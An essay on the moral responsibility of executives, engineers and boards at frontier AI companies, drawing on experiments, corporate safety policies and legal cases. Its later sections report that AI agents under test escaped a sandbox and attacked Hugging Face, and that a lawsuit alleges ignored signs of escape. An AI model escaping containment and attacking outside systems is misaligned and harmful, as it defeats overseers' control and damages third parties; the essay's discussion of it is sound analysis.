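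Several experiments have tested whether people behave worse when they think their own choice won't matter. In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (2020), Falk, Neuber and Szech offered participants, mainly students, €10 if they would let the researchers kill a healthy young mouse. Participants first watched a video showing how mice die in a gas chamber. Of the 124 people who each decided about one mouse, 46.0% took the money. Another 128 people decided in groups of eight, each with eight mice that would all die if even one member took the money. In these groups, 58.6% of people took it, and all the mice died.

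That difference is only just statistically significant (p = 0.04), but it was clearer in a second experiment, which used a charity for children with cancer. People could keep €10 or let the charity have €15. When deciding alone, 39.7% kept the money, compared with 58.3% in groups of eight, where one selfish choice cancelled all eight members' donations. When the groups played again after learning the first round's results, their share rose by 12.5 percentage points, while the share among people deciding alone barely changed.

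People's beliefs about the other group members explain much of this. Those who thought it less likely that everyone else would spare the mice took the money more often. In an earlier version of the study (Falk and Szech 2017), 17 people guessed that nobody else in their group would choose to kill, and only one of them chose to kill. Uninvolved observers of the charity experiment (87 people) made much the same estimates as the participants, which suggests that the participants did not invent pessimistic beliefs to justify taking the money. Nearly a fifth of those who thought they had no chance of saving the mice still refused the money.

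Ziegler and colleagues tested the question in an experimental market. Five buyers and five sellers traded, and each trade cancelled a donation of about €1.50 to UNICEF for measles vaccines. In two versions, each person could make only one trade or only three, so anyone who held back reduced the total. In another version, any trader could supply or buy everything, so holding back left the trade to someone else. The least profitable trades gave the buyer and seller as little as €0.20 to share. In the version where anyone could step in, 83% of participants tried to make these trades, compared with 16% and 32% in the others.

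To test whether a few ruthless traders had taken over the market, the experimenters formed groups of people with similar moral attitudes, and found just as much harmful trading. Participants also became more active when told that many traders had been active in an earlier session. In a newer experiment, Holzmann (2026) found that emissions rose when a market had two consumers instead of one, apparently because the second consumer bought what the first declined, not because people expected to be replaced.

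Björn Bartling and Yagiz Özdemir tested whether people are more likely to take a selfish action when someone else could take it if they didn't. *The limits to moral erosion in markets* (Bartling and Özdemir, 2017) reported that people ignored the possibility of replacement if a social norm condemned the action, but were more inclined to act selfishly if there was no such norm. In a 2015 talk, *Social Norms and the Replacement Logic*, Bartling said that people seemed to focus on their own conduct when there was a clear norm and on the outcome when there wasn't. The journal version (Bartling and Özdemir, 2023) is more cautious and calls the data "consistent with the possibility" that a clear norm limits the excuse that someone else would do it.

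The caution seems wise, because Ziegler and colleagues found that participants rated the trades about equally inappropriate in all three markets and made them anyway. Endorsing a norm may not be enough to make people follow it when they are sure someone else will break it. In any case, there is no settled norm against working at a frontier AI company, and even people who fear the technology disagree about working at one. Bartling and Özdemir's findings suggest that people would find the excuse persuasive in that situation.

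The experiments don't show that the excuse is a bad argument. A member of one of the mouse groups who expected someone else to take the money was right that refusing would cost €10 and save no mice. But the experiments are evidence against treating the excuse as a harmless description of the facts, because believing it made people more likely to do what it excused.

### The company's version of the excuse

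Executives make the same argument about whole companies, saying that if theirs stopped, a less careful rival would build the technology. This is closer to George's case than to the ordinary engineer's, because the substitute would supposedly be worse rather than equally bad. If the claim is true, the company's work may lower the total risk, in which case a consequentialist would say it needs no excuse.

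The claim that a less careful rival would otherwise do the work holds only if the rival really is less careful, could reach the same capabilities about as soon, and is not being sped up by the careful company. 80,000 Hours accepts that an unusually responsible company could reduce the danger by moving faster, but adds that such a company must actually exist. It also offers some evidence that one company can improve others. After Anthropic published a policy in 2023 that tied safety measures to its models' abilities, OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced similar policies within about a year, apparently under Anthropic's influence. But Häggström argues that distrust of existing developers kept producing new ones and sped up the race. A company that stays at the frontier also trains people whom rivals can hire and shows investors what is possible.

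A company is also harder to replace than an employee. If one of the three or four leading developers closed, its rivals could hire its staff and rent its data centres, but this would take time, and the staff's shared understanding of how a particular model works might be lost. On Beckers's account, the first company would still have caused whatever its own model did, even if a rival was certain to finish the work.

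Economic theory gives the excuse that someone else would do the job less support than people tend to assume. Dewatripont and Tirole (2022) modelled competing firms whose owners care about the consequences of their actions, and found that intense competition need not crowd out their ethics. But they also found that competition may lower the standards of non-profits and of firms that start with unusually high ones. A company founded to be more careful than the rest of its industry might be such a firm.

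The excuse that someone else would do the job can be true for each company but false for all of them together. Suppose the executives of each of three leading developers say they would stop if the other two did. Each can correctly add that stopping alone would achieve little. But this is true for the first company because the other two are carrying on, which they are doing partly because of the first. Each company treats the others' plans as fixed, and they treat its plans the same way. If the three made this excuse jointly, they could point only to companies further behind or in other countries, which might need years to catch up.

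The mouse groups faced the same problem. Falk and colleagues estimated from people's choices and beliefs that the average participant would have needed about €71 to accept the deaths of eight mice. Fewer than 9% would have killed eight mice for €10 if they had decided alone. Yet every group killed all of its mice, because one person willing to take the money was enough and everyone could guess that their group had one. By their own values, the participants would have done better if all of them had refused.

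How far this undermines the race argument depends on what the rivals want. If every leading company would prefer that all of them stop, the obstacle is trust, and the excuse holds only until someone can arrange a credible agreement. Executives who sincerely rely on the excuse would then have good reason to state publicly the terms on which they would stop, and to let outsiders check that they had. If at least one rival would go ahead regardless, the excuse holds with respect to that rival, but it supports doing only as much as is needed to keep the rival from causing a disaster, which may be much less than racing to stay in front.

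### Quit, or stay because the replacement would care less

The forum discussion *Do you work at an AI lab?* opens with a post urging employees of Anthropic, Google, Meta and similar companies to quit. The first person to reply puts the chance that AI will kill everyone at over 50% but still advises them to stay. This commenter argues that a replacement would probably be almost as good at capabilities research and would "care far less" about the danger. Humanity's chances are therefore better, on this view, if worried employees remain, ready for a day when many of them can together press management for a pause.

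The first writer answers that the time for a pause is now, and that advancing AI at present is immoral and undemocratic. The second objects that this is a moral framework, not a practical one. They are talking past each other much as Bartling described, because the first is concerned with the reader's own conduct and the second with the outcome. The first writer also makes a practical case, predicting that striking researchers would attract so much press attention that the company couldn't risk firing them. The second thinks a strike would fail at the time but might work in a year or two.

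The advice to stay raises George's dilemma for someone who already works in the laboratory, and whether it is right depends on facts that the writer doesn't supply. If the worried researcher is even slightly better than their replacement at making models powerful, that difference counts against staying for as long as they remain. The chance that their concern will one day change a decision counts in favor. That chance may be enough to justify staying if the researcher argues about releases and has a manager who listens. But if they keep their fear private and spend each day making the next model stronger, the company gets the same work it would have got from a replacement who didn't care.

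## Decision authority: executives, boards and people who carry out orders

A chief executive can stop a training run with one decision, while an engineer who resigns may slow the company down very little. In autumn 2026 Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data, by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company mainly wanted time to secure the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and improve its alignment, and that no security incident had caused the delay. OpenAI had halted training of its latest models for two weeks that August, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026).

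### What authority adds to blame

The most obvious reason to blame people in authority more is that they can stop the act. Refusing also tends to be less risky for them. A chief executive can reject a launch as an ordinary part of the job, whereas an engineer who refuses may be fired.

Authority also shapes what other people can choose. An executive who sets a release date two weeks after training ends limits how much testing the safety staff can do. If the executive also ties bonuses to that date, staff have a financial reason to hide bad results. A tester who then fakes a result is to blame for faking it, but the executive made the fraud more likely without ordering it.

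If Zimmerman is right that responsibility isn't a fixed total, the executive's larger share does not reduce the tester's, or that of anyone else lower down. Under the Nuremberg Principles, which the United Nations' International Law Commission set out in 1950, an order does not relieve people of responsibility if they had a real moral choice. Most engineers at AI companies have such a choice because they can resign. They have a better excuse if they reasonably trusted colleagues whose job was to check for danger, but that depends on whether those colleagues could stop the work.

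### Who can stop a model

At Anthropic, the people who understand the risks best advise two executives, who decide whether to go ahead. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Internal experts draft the report and other staff criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether to proceed with development or release. They tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust afterwards.

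The one exception is when Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the risk that rivals create anyway, which is a version of the excuse that someone else would do it. The board and the trust must then both approve the report, so directors and trustees who sign can't later say that the executives merely informed them.

In ordinary cases the trust has no veto over a release under this policy. It can ask for an outside review and must approve the reviewers, but trustees who wanted to block a model would have to persuade the directors or elect different ones. At least 200 employees see the full risk reports, and staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously, but they can't halt a launch.

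OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 describes a similar chain. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and the board can reverse the decision. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework leaves approval to internal councils and doesn't rank them.

| Company | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can overrule |
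|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Internal experts | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The board; the board and trust must both approve if the case leans on rivals' risks |
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive, or someone the chief executive appoints | The board, whose Safety and Security Committee can delay a release |
| Google DeepMind | Staff who test the model and plan the response | One or more internal councils, such as the AGI Safety Council | The framework names nobody |

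Thompson wanted organisations to say in advance whom to blame if oversight fails. Anthropic and OpenAI come fairly close, because each assigns the decision to one or two people. At Google DeepMind, several councils decide, so it would be harder to say who should have stopped a bad decision.

### Anthropic's changed promise to pause

A company can also limit its executives' discretion by promising in advance to stop under certain conditions, as Anthropic did in its earlier policies. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that these policies matched levels of capability with the protections needed to keep risk acceptable. If the protections weren't ready, the original policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

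Anthropic dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026. It told reporters that the change reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. The new policy explains more fully that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic now separates what it will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

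Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations involving "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace its own research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. If it has such a model or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, it will delay until its own protections are as good as theirs.

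Neither promise covers a close race against careless rivals, the situation executives usually describe when they defend carrying on. Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider pausing" in that case. Mowshowitz, in his review of the change, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complains that the company has basically given up on hard commitments and will rely on arguments it finds reasonable.

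Anthropic could answer that a promise it no longer expected to keep would have misled the public. The autumn delay also shows that it can slow down without a rule requiring it. But the change leaves more to the judgement of a few people. An executive who paused under the old policy could say that the rule required it, whereas one who carries on in a close race under the new policy has chosen to, and is more clearly answerable for that choice. The executives also helped make the change, since the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose amendments and the board approves them after consulting the trust.

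### The Zyklon B trial

In March 1946 a British military court in Hamburg tried three men from Tesch & Stabenow, a firm that arranged supplies of Zyklon B, a poison gas for killing lice and other vermin. The SS also used the gas to murder people at Auschwitz and other camps, and prosecutors accused the men of supplying it while knowing this. The court had to decide how far down the company's hierarchy guilt extended. *The Zyklon B Case*, in the United Nations War Crimes Commission's *Law-Reports of Trials of War Criminals* (1947), summarises the evidence and speeches.

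Bruno Tesch owned the firm. His deputy, Karl Weinbacher, had full power to act for him and ran the business while Tesch travelled, sometimes for 200 days a year. In a statement that The National Archives has published, Tesch said that all incoming orders went through Weinbacher. Joachim Drosihn, a zoologist, was the senior gassing technician. He checked delousing chambers, including some in concentration camps, and the witnesses agreed that he had nothing to do with sales.

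The Judge Advocate, who advised the court on the law, said the court had to be sure that the gas had killed Allied nationals, that the firm had supplied it, and that the accused knew what it was for. In Drosihn's case, he also asked whether there was any evidence that Drosihn could have influenced or prevented the deliveries to Auschwitz. If there was none, Drosihn could not be found guilty, whatever he knew.

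The court acquitted Drosihn, convicted the other two and sentenced them to death. The report gives no reasons for the verdicts, so the judges may have acquitted Drosihn because he lacked influence or because they doubted that he knew of the gassings. He denied knowing of them, but testified that he had once told Tesch about seeing things in the camps that were contrary to human dignity. A German exhibition text from Lernwerkstatt Neuengamme (2017) attributes his acquittal to the lack of proof that he influenced sales. Drosihn later returned to the firm as a partner.

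Weinbacher's conviction is more relevant to senior executives. The Judge Advocate acknowledged that no conversation or document directly showed that Weinbacher knew how Auschwitz was using the gas. The prosecution argued that anyone who ran the firm for so much of the year must have known what Tesch knew. Weinbacher's lawyer replied that he was only an employee, like the bookkeeper Emil Sehm and the stenographer Erna Biagini. Both had testified to reading a travel report about using the gas on people, yet nobody had charged them. Weinbacher's authority therefore counted against him both because he could have refused the orders and because his position made it hard to believe that he did not know what they were for.

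The comparison with AI companies is limited to this reasoning about rank. These men supplied a genocide, and the charge required them to know that their customer was murdering people, whereas AI executives know at most of a risk. The influence test is also a low standard for moral judgement. Even if Drosihn could not have stopped one delivery, he could have left the firm, and on Kutz's view he might be complicit because he did his part in its business. An engineer who trains a dangerous model is also closer to the harm than Drosihn was to the sales, since the engineer helps make the product.

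### A company president and a rat-infested warehouse

American law sometimes holds senior officers liable for what they failed to prevent. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a national food chain with about 36,000 employees, when inspectors found rodents in a Baltimore warehouse. The government prosecuted both the company and Park, who said he had relied on dependable subordinates. Prosecutors responded with evidence that regulators had already warned him about dirty conditions in another warehouse, so he had reason to know that delegating wasn't working.

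In *United States v. Park* (1975), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the conviction of Park, a corporate officer who had been fined $250. Under this ruling, an officer with enough authority must look for violations, correct them and put measures in place to prevent them. An officer can defend against the charge by showing that they were powerless to prevent the violation.

The food and drug statute imposes strict liability, so prosecutors didn't have to prove that Park meant harm or acted carelessly. The statute doesn't apply to AI models, and a small fine for dirty food is far less serious than blame for a catastrophe. But the point about warnings still applies. Once executives know that a safeguard has failed, they can no longer defend themselves by saying that they trusted the people running it.

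AI companies were warned in July 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, during a test. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive wrote that every frontier company should act as if this had happened to it, and that similar but less severe incidents had occurred elsewhere, including at Anthropic. By that standard, no leading AI executive could claim to be surprised if another swarm escaped.

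The reasoning also applies to directors and trustees. Even if directors don't have to approve a particular launch, they can dismiss the chief executive. If they learn that safety reviews keep finding serious problems too late and do nothing, they have failed to use that power.

### Helping someone else do it

People often feel less responsible when someone else performs the harmful act. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the early 1960s, an experimenter told participants to give a man what they believed were increasingly strong electric shocks. In the best-known version, 26 of 40 participants (65%) continued to 450 volts. In a variation that Milgram described in *Obedience to Authority* (1974), an actor pressed the switch, and the participant only carried out supporting tasks that kept the session going. In that variation, 37 of 40 (92.5%) continued to the end.

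Milgram thought that a competent manager of a destructive organisation could give the violent jobs to the most callous people and the supporting jobs to everyone else. Most jobs at an AI company are supporting jobs, because nobody there would directly carry out an attack that someone made with a model. But engineers have less excuse for going along than Milgram's participants did, because engineers have months to think and can talk to friends, while the participants had less than an hour to decide, with an experimenter standing over them.

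A later experiment, reported in Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher's *Shifting the Blame* (2012), tested whether people can escape blame by passing a decision on. Participants were in groups of four. One person could give everyone 5 points, or give 9 each to themselves and a second person and 1 each to the other two. The first person could also hand this choice to the second. In some sessions, a recipient could then pay to punish the others.

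When the second person chose the unfair split, recipients mostly punished that person and largely spared the one who had delegated the choice. People seemed to expect this, since 55% delegated the decision when they could be punished, but only 17% did when they could not.

The person who started with the power in this experiment gave up all control over the result, so their lenient treatment is limited evidence against the view that authority increases blame. An executive who delegates a launch decision can usually still reverse it, and also chooses the person who makes it and sets their pay. The experiment is a better guide to what executives may gain from delegating than to how much blame they deserve.

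### Whether competition and investors leave a choice

Executives can argue that they have less freedom than their titles suggest, because if they slow down, rivals will overtake them and investors will take their money elsewhere. Tesch's lawyer also pleaded pressure, arguing that the SS would have got what it wanted by other means. The court still sentenced Tesch to death, even though the SS was far more dangerous to refuse than any shareholder.

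The argument that investors wouldn't tolerate a delay is weak in Anthropic's case. Wise (2026) notes in *Anthropic IPO Live* that no one can outvote Amodei and the other founders. Popular AI (2026) suggests in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that their control could protect long-term research from demands for quicker returns. Shareholders can still sell, and a company that buys enormous amounts of computing power can't ignore its share price. But Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* that the shares rose by about 8% in early trading when Amodei announced the six-week delay. One morning's trading doesn't show that investors like delays, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that they would never accept one.

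The pressure from rivals is more serious. Lotz quotes Amodei as saying that leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", so a six-week delay is a substantial sacrifice. But a company three months ahead could delay for six weeks and still keep about half its lead. Competition can therefore explain why a company won't stop for two years, but not why it can't test for another month.

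In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. He is justifying the decision to carry on as right, rather than excusing it by claiming that he has no real choice. An executive can't easily rely on both arguments, because being free to stop for good reasons undercuts the claim that competition decides everything.

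### Asking for limits while building

In his first essay, published in September 2026, Amodei called on companies to improve their models more slowly. He argued that this was necessary because AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and because the Hugging Face attack suggested that a more capable swarm could do catastrophic damage. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits with government help, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. He thought another year or two for alignment research could greatly reduce the danger.

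The second essay, in November, set out principles for a law covering risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and the overall pace of development. Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not get there first, the benefits are large, and he believes companies can build it safely. Anthropic would meanwhile wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research to make later models more capable. Parekh notes that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days.

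That gap isn't necessarily hypocrisy. Someone can support higher taxes for everyone without sending the government extra money, because one person's payment achieves little compared with a general tax. But the comparison assumes the company's own conduct does little harm. If a 60-day wait is needed to keep a dangerous model from building its successor, then waiting 14 days leaves most of that danger in place, whatever rivals do.

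In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects that a company winning the AI race is a poor choice to set its speed. This is an argument for public control, which Amodei also wants in some form, but it is a reason to distrust the details he proposes, since he and his rivals have an interest in rules they can easily meet.

### The case for and against acting alone

The best argument for restraint by one company is that its executives control that company and not the others. They can pause and remove the risk from its next model without waiting for Congress or a treaty. A pause also gives safety researchers time and makes the company's warnings more believable. If the leading company stops, rivals lose some of their reason to hurry, and its imitators have less to copy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that Anthropic could still influence safety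 practices from second place, and that by leading it draws others into the race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safeguards. Amodei accepts that being ahead speeds up the field and that his strategy would work to some extent from behind.

The argument against pausing is that less careful rivals might take the lead. Amodei says Anthropic raises standards by competing. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that once a few recruits have done so, those companies "almost without fail" become more interested in the practice. A company that stopped would attract fewer recruits, earn less and eventually lose its knowledge of the newest models.

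The strength of that objection depends on how long the pause lasts and how rivals respond, and nobody has tested their response for long. The objection is strong against a company shutting down for years while others continue, but much weaker against longer tests, a delayed training run or a 60-day wait by a leading company. Rivals may also be more willing to follow than the objection assumes, since ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Amodei and Sam Altman agree that development needs to slow down.

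For executives who sincerely want to pause, an agreement between companies would be better than acting alone, but competition law may prevent one. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) warns that American antitrust law, which restricts deals between competitors, might bar companies from agreeing to pause. Amodei also says that some forms of coordination need government support. This gives executives a fair excuse for not having signed such an agreement. It doesn't excuse an executive who lobbies against a law that would permit one, and it doesn't apply to a delay that a company could choose on its own.

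## Knowledge: what insiders believe and what they ought to find out

Executives, engineers and investors can contribute to the same risk with very different ideas of what they are doing. Criminal law grades blame partly by what people had in mind. American codes based on the Model Penal Code, a template for state criminal law, distinguish purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence, and most people's moral judgements follow roughly the same order. At an AI company the four grades might look like this:

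- **Intending harm.** An engineer secretly removes a model's safeguards so that a friend can use it to attack a hospital.
- **Knowing that harm will come.** A product manager launches a tool that imitates voices. With millions of users, some are certain to commit fraud with it. The manager regrets this but wants the sales.
- **Consciously taking a risk.** An executive thinks there is a 1% chance that a new model will help someone make a biological weapon, and releases it without further tests to meet a deadline.
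- **Failing to notice a risk one should have noticed.** In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that catch dangerous requests, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company had not noticed it earlier. The staff in charge were negligent only if a reasonable check would have found it sooner.

Hardly anyone at a frontier AI company wants a catastrophe or thinks one is certain, so the dispute is mostly about recklessness and negligence. To be reckless, a person must knowingly take a risk that is unjustified, which is why surgeons who operate knowing the risks aren't usually reckless.

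A person can also meet the "knowledge" condition with a belief that falls short of knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) gives an example from the philosopher Gideon Rosen. Dorfman wants to poison his wife, and he buys arsenic from a chemist notorious for selling sugar as arsenic. This time the arsenic is real, and she dies. Dorfman believed the chemist without good reason, so he didn't know that it was arsenic, but he is just as much to blame as if he had. Likewise, an engineer who believes that a model is dangerous, even on weak evidence, can't use the excuse that they didn't know.

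### What insiders have said

After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, two of his former colleagues there publicly said they shared his fear. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* reports that Evan Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads research on overseeing models at Anthropic, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

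Marks was giving a personal impression of his colleagues. If it is accurate, the people who could most easily stop a dangerous model are also the ones who fear it most, and few of them could claim after a catastrophe that they hadn't been warned. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, had joined its board and safety committee that same week. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, he has written that he expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without more robust alignment, so as a director he can't later claim not to have considered the possibility.

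The same article lists other estimates. Dario Amodei has put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%, Elon Musk has put the risk as high as 20%, and Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has estimated a 10–20% chance that AI causes human extinction. These figures measure different things. Hubinger's is the chance that everyone dies within ten years, while Amodei's may include disasters that most people would survive.

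Evidence about researchers in general is older. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) cites a survey of machine-learning researchers that AI Impacts ran in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. The typical respondent gave a 5% chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when the question was specifically about losing control of advanced systems. The survey covered the whole research field, so it shows that the fear was not confined to staff at frontier companies, but it is too old to show much about what researchers think now. Nolan also reports that more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies signed a letter in July 2026 calling for tools to slow automated AI development. People chose whether to sign, so the letter can't show what share of staff agree with it.

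Axios points out that inside a lab, a 10% estimate can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent. That makes the figure a poor forecast, but it doesn't make the person who gives it less responsible, because someone who says 10% and means "I have no idea" still believes the danger is too large to ignore.

### Whether blame must trace back to a knowing failure

Many people at these companies have no estimate because they have never looked into the question. Boult's *Epistemic Complicity* uses an example from Lepora and Goodin to show when ignorance is an excuse. A man asks a doctor for sleeping pills, which he will secretly give his husband so that he can go out with a lover. A doctor who knows this and prescribes the pills for the fee is complicit, but one who doesn't know and couldn't reasonably have been expected to know is not. A third doctor, who doesn't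 know but would have found out by asking one obvious question, falls between the two.

Most people would call that doctor's ignorance culpable, but Rosen's account of what makes ignorance culpable excuses far more people than common sense does. Michael Zimmerman made the argument first, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with an example. John presses what he thinks is a light switch, but it starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on, and she breaks her arm. John had thrown away the instruction booklet without reading it.

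People can't believe things at will, so if John is to blame for his false belief, he must be to blame for something he did earlier, such as throwing the booklet away. But if he didn't realise he ought to read the booklet, he is to blame for throwing it away only if he was to blame for not realising this, which depends on something he did earlier still. John is therefore to blame only if, at some point in this chain, he did something he believed to be wrong.

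Philosophers call such an act akratic, meaning that it goes against the person's own judgement. According to the blog post *On Rosen's MR Skepticism* (2009), Rosen adds that we rarely have good enough grounds to call an act akratic, so we are almost never entitled to be confident that a person is blameworthy. He does not deny that people do wrong, and his notes for an early version, *Responsibility and Moral Ignorance* (Rosen, 1999), separate whether an act was wrong from whether the person who did it is responsible. *Culpability and Ignorance* (Rosen, 2003) applies the excuse to ignorance about right and wrong as well as to ignorance of facts.

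That extension has an odd result at an AI company. Suppose it is wrong to build these systems now. On Rosen's view, an engineer who accepts Hubinger's figure but sincerely thinks the work is right would not be blameworthy, unless that opinion results from some knowing failure. A colleague who does the same work believing it is wrong would be blameworthy.

Rosen's critics attack different steps:

- Elizabeth Harman, who replied to Rosen in *Does Moral Ignorance Exculpate* (Harman, 2011), denies that people must believe they are acting wrongly. It is enough to be aware of whatever makes the act wrong. An engineer who knows that the work might kill people has that awareness, whatever they conclude from it.
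- Other philosophers deny that the relevant belief must be in a person's mind at the time. A babysitter who forgets a child's allergy and serves the wrong food seems blameworthy. If only conscious beliefs counted, people could also protect themselves from blame by not thinking about what they were doing.
- The chapter *On Culpable Ignorance and Akrasia* answers Neil Levy, who holds that only people who knowingly mismanage their beliefs were rationally able to do better. It argues that someone can have this ability without ever having knowingly failed to use it.

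The critics have the better case where a job includes a duty to find things out. Rosen accepts that people have such duties, but blames them only for breaches they recognise at the time. That would excuse a safety reviewer who was too careless to think of opening the test results, but blame one who felt guilty about skipping a page. Rosen's argument is more persuasive as advice to outsiders, who seldom know what an engineer was thinking when skipping a talk on AI risk and so have a reason to hesitate before blaming a particular person.

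### Secrecy, avoidance and the opinions of colleagues

AI companies keep secrets between teams partly because a leaked training method would help their rivals. An engineer who asks for a test result and gets no answer has an excuse for not knowing it. But they know that someone is withholding it, and if they keep working anyway, they are accepting a risk whose size they can't estimate. An engineer who doesn't know the test took place has a better excuse.

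Blame may then shift to the people who keep others uninformed. Boult uses the term "epistemic complicity" for people who voluntarily contribute to someone else's failure to reason or inquire properly. If they don't know that they are contributing, or that the other person is failing, their ignorance must be culpable. Boult's example is Carl, a newscaster who broadcasts divisive monologues for the ratings and largely disbelieves them. His viewers are at fault for their careless beliefs, and Carl is complicit in that fault even though he doesn't share their aims.

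A research manager could do something similar by mocking anyone who mentions extinction until the junior staff stop reading about it. The manager has then helped cause their failure to inquire properly. Forging a safety report is a different kind of wrong. If the forgery would convince any careful reader, the people who believe it haven't reasoned badly, so the forger has deceived them but isn't complicit in any failure of theirs.

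Some people deliberately stay ignorant. Even Rosen can blame an engineer who mutes the company's safety channel because reading it makes it hard to keep working, if the engineer feels that they ought to read it. Someone who finds the subject dull and has never felt any duty to follow it is harder to judge. Rosen would probably excuse them, while his critics could ask what a conscientious person in that job would have read. That would certainly include the risk report for someone who decides how long to test a model, but it might be no more than a newspaper article for a recruiter.

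Beliefs also spread among colleagues. Coxon had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, and Nolan quotes his view that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", whereas Anthropic's understand the risks but are caught in a race. If he is right, people with similar training have reached different opinions at different companies. Some of this difference must be due to selection, because worried people may prefer Anthropic. But colleagues can also make one another more or less afraid, and highly paid people may come to favour whichever opinion allows them to stay. Nobody can simply choose what to believe, so it is fairer to judge people by what they did about these influences, for example whether they ever discussed the matter with a well-informed outsider who disagreed.

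### The careful sceptic and the worried colleague

Suppose a researcher has read the best arguments that AI could cause human extinction, has answers to them and puts the chance at one in a thousand. If they studied the question honestly and thoroughly, they have a strong excuse even if the estimate turns out to be badly wrong. Otherwise we would be blaming them merely for being mistaken about a question on which experts disagree.

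The researcher's excuse is weaker if they ignored the fact that their colleagues disagreed. Suppose the researcher is 80% confident in their own figure of 0.1%, and gives a 20% chance that their worried colleagues are right to say 10%. Their overall estimate should then be about 2.1% (0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 10%), which is 21 times their original figure. They could reasonably reply that 20% is too generous, because people who fear AI are drawn to jobs in AI safety and so their estimates are higher than the evidence supports. But even a 1% chance that the colleagues are right would double the researcher's estimate to about 0.2%. A sceptic therefore needs to be very sure of the arguments before treating the risk as negligible.

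It is harder to compare an engineer who thinks the risk is large and stays at the company with a colleague who never asked about the risk. Criminal law usually treats recklessness as worse than negligence, and Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame also depends on what a person believed beforehand. By those standards the worried engineer is more to blame, yet people shouldn't be able to reduce their blame by refusing to find out about the risk.

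The colleague's blame depends largely on why they never asked. If they suspected the answer and avoided finding out, they too were consciously taking a risk. American courts often treat such "wilful blindness" as equivalent to knowledge. If they work in payroll and the question never came up, they are much less to blame. The worried engineer may have stayed to make the company safer, which could justify the decision if that is true. The colleague can't offer that justification, because they never thought about the danger. But a worried engineer who stays only because the work is interesting seems more blameworthy than someone who honestly never considered the danger.

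None of this is a reason to think worse of people for publishing their estimates. Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers tone down their language for the press but express fear in private. Someone who shares Hubinger's belief and conceals it takes the same risk and also keeps the public from learning about it.

### What the Hugging Face attack made foreseeable

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. The agents were supposed to stay inside an isolated environment called a sandbox. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to the tests, according to KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco.

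California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and was testing them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It alleges that the company deliberately left out safeguards during testing, and that in the weeks before the attack it "ignored or missed signs" that agents had already escaped. The state still has to prove these claims, and "ignored or missed" covers two degrees of blame, since ignoring the signs would be reckless but missing them would be at most negligent. A nonprofit's separate lawsuit goes further and alleges that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were out of control, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*.

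Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the state seemed to be singling the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. This may be a fair complaint about unequal treatment, but it is a weak defence against the charge that the danger was foreseeable, because OpenAI could foresee a danger that every major lab has identified.

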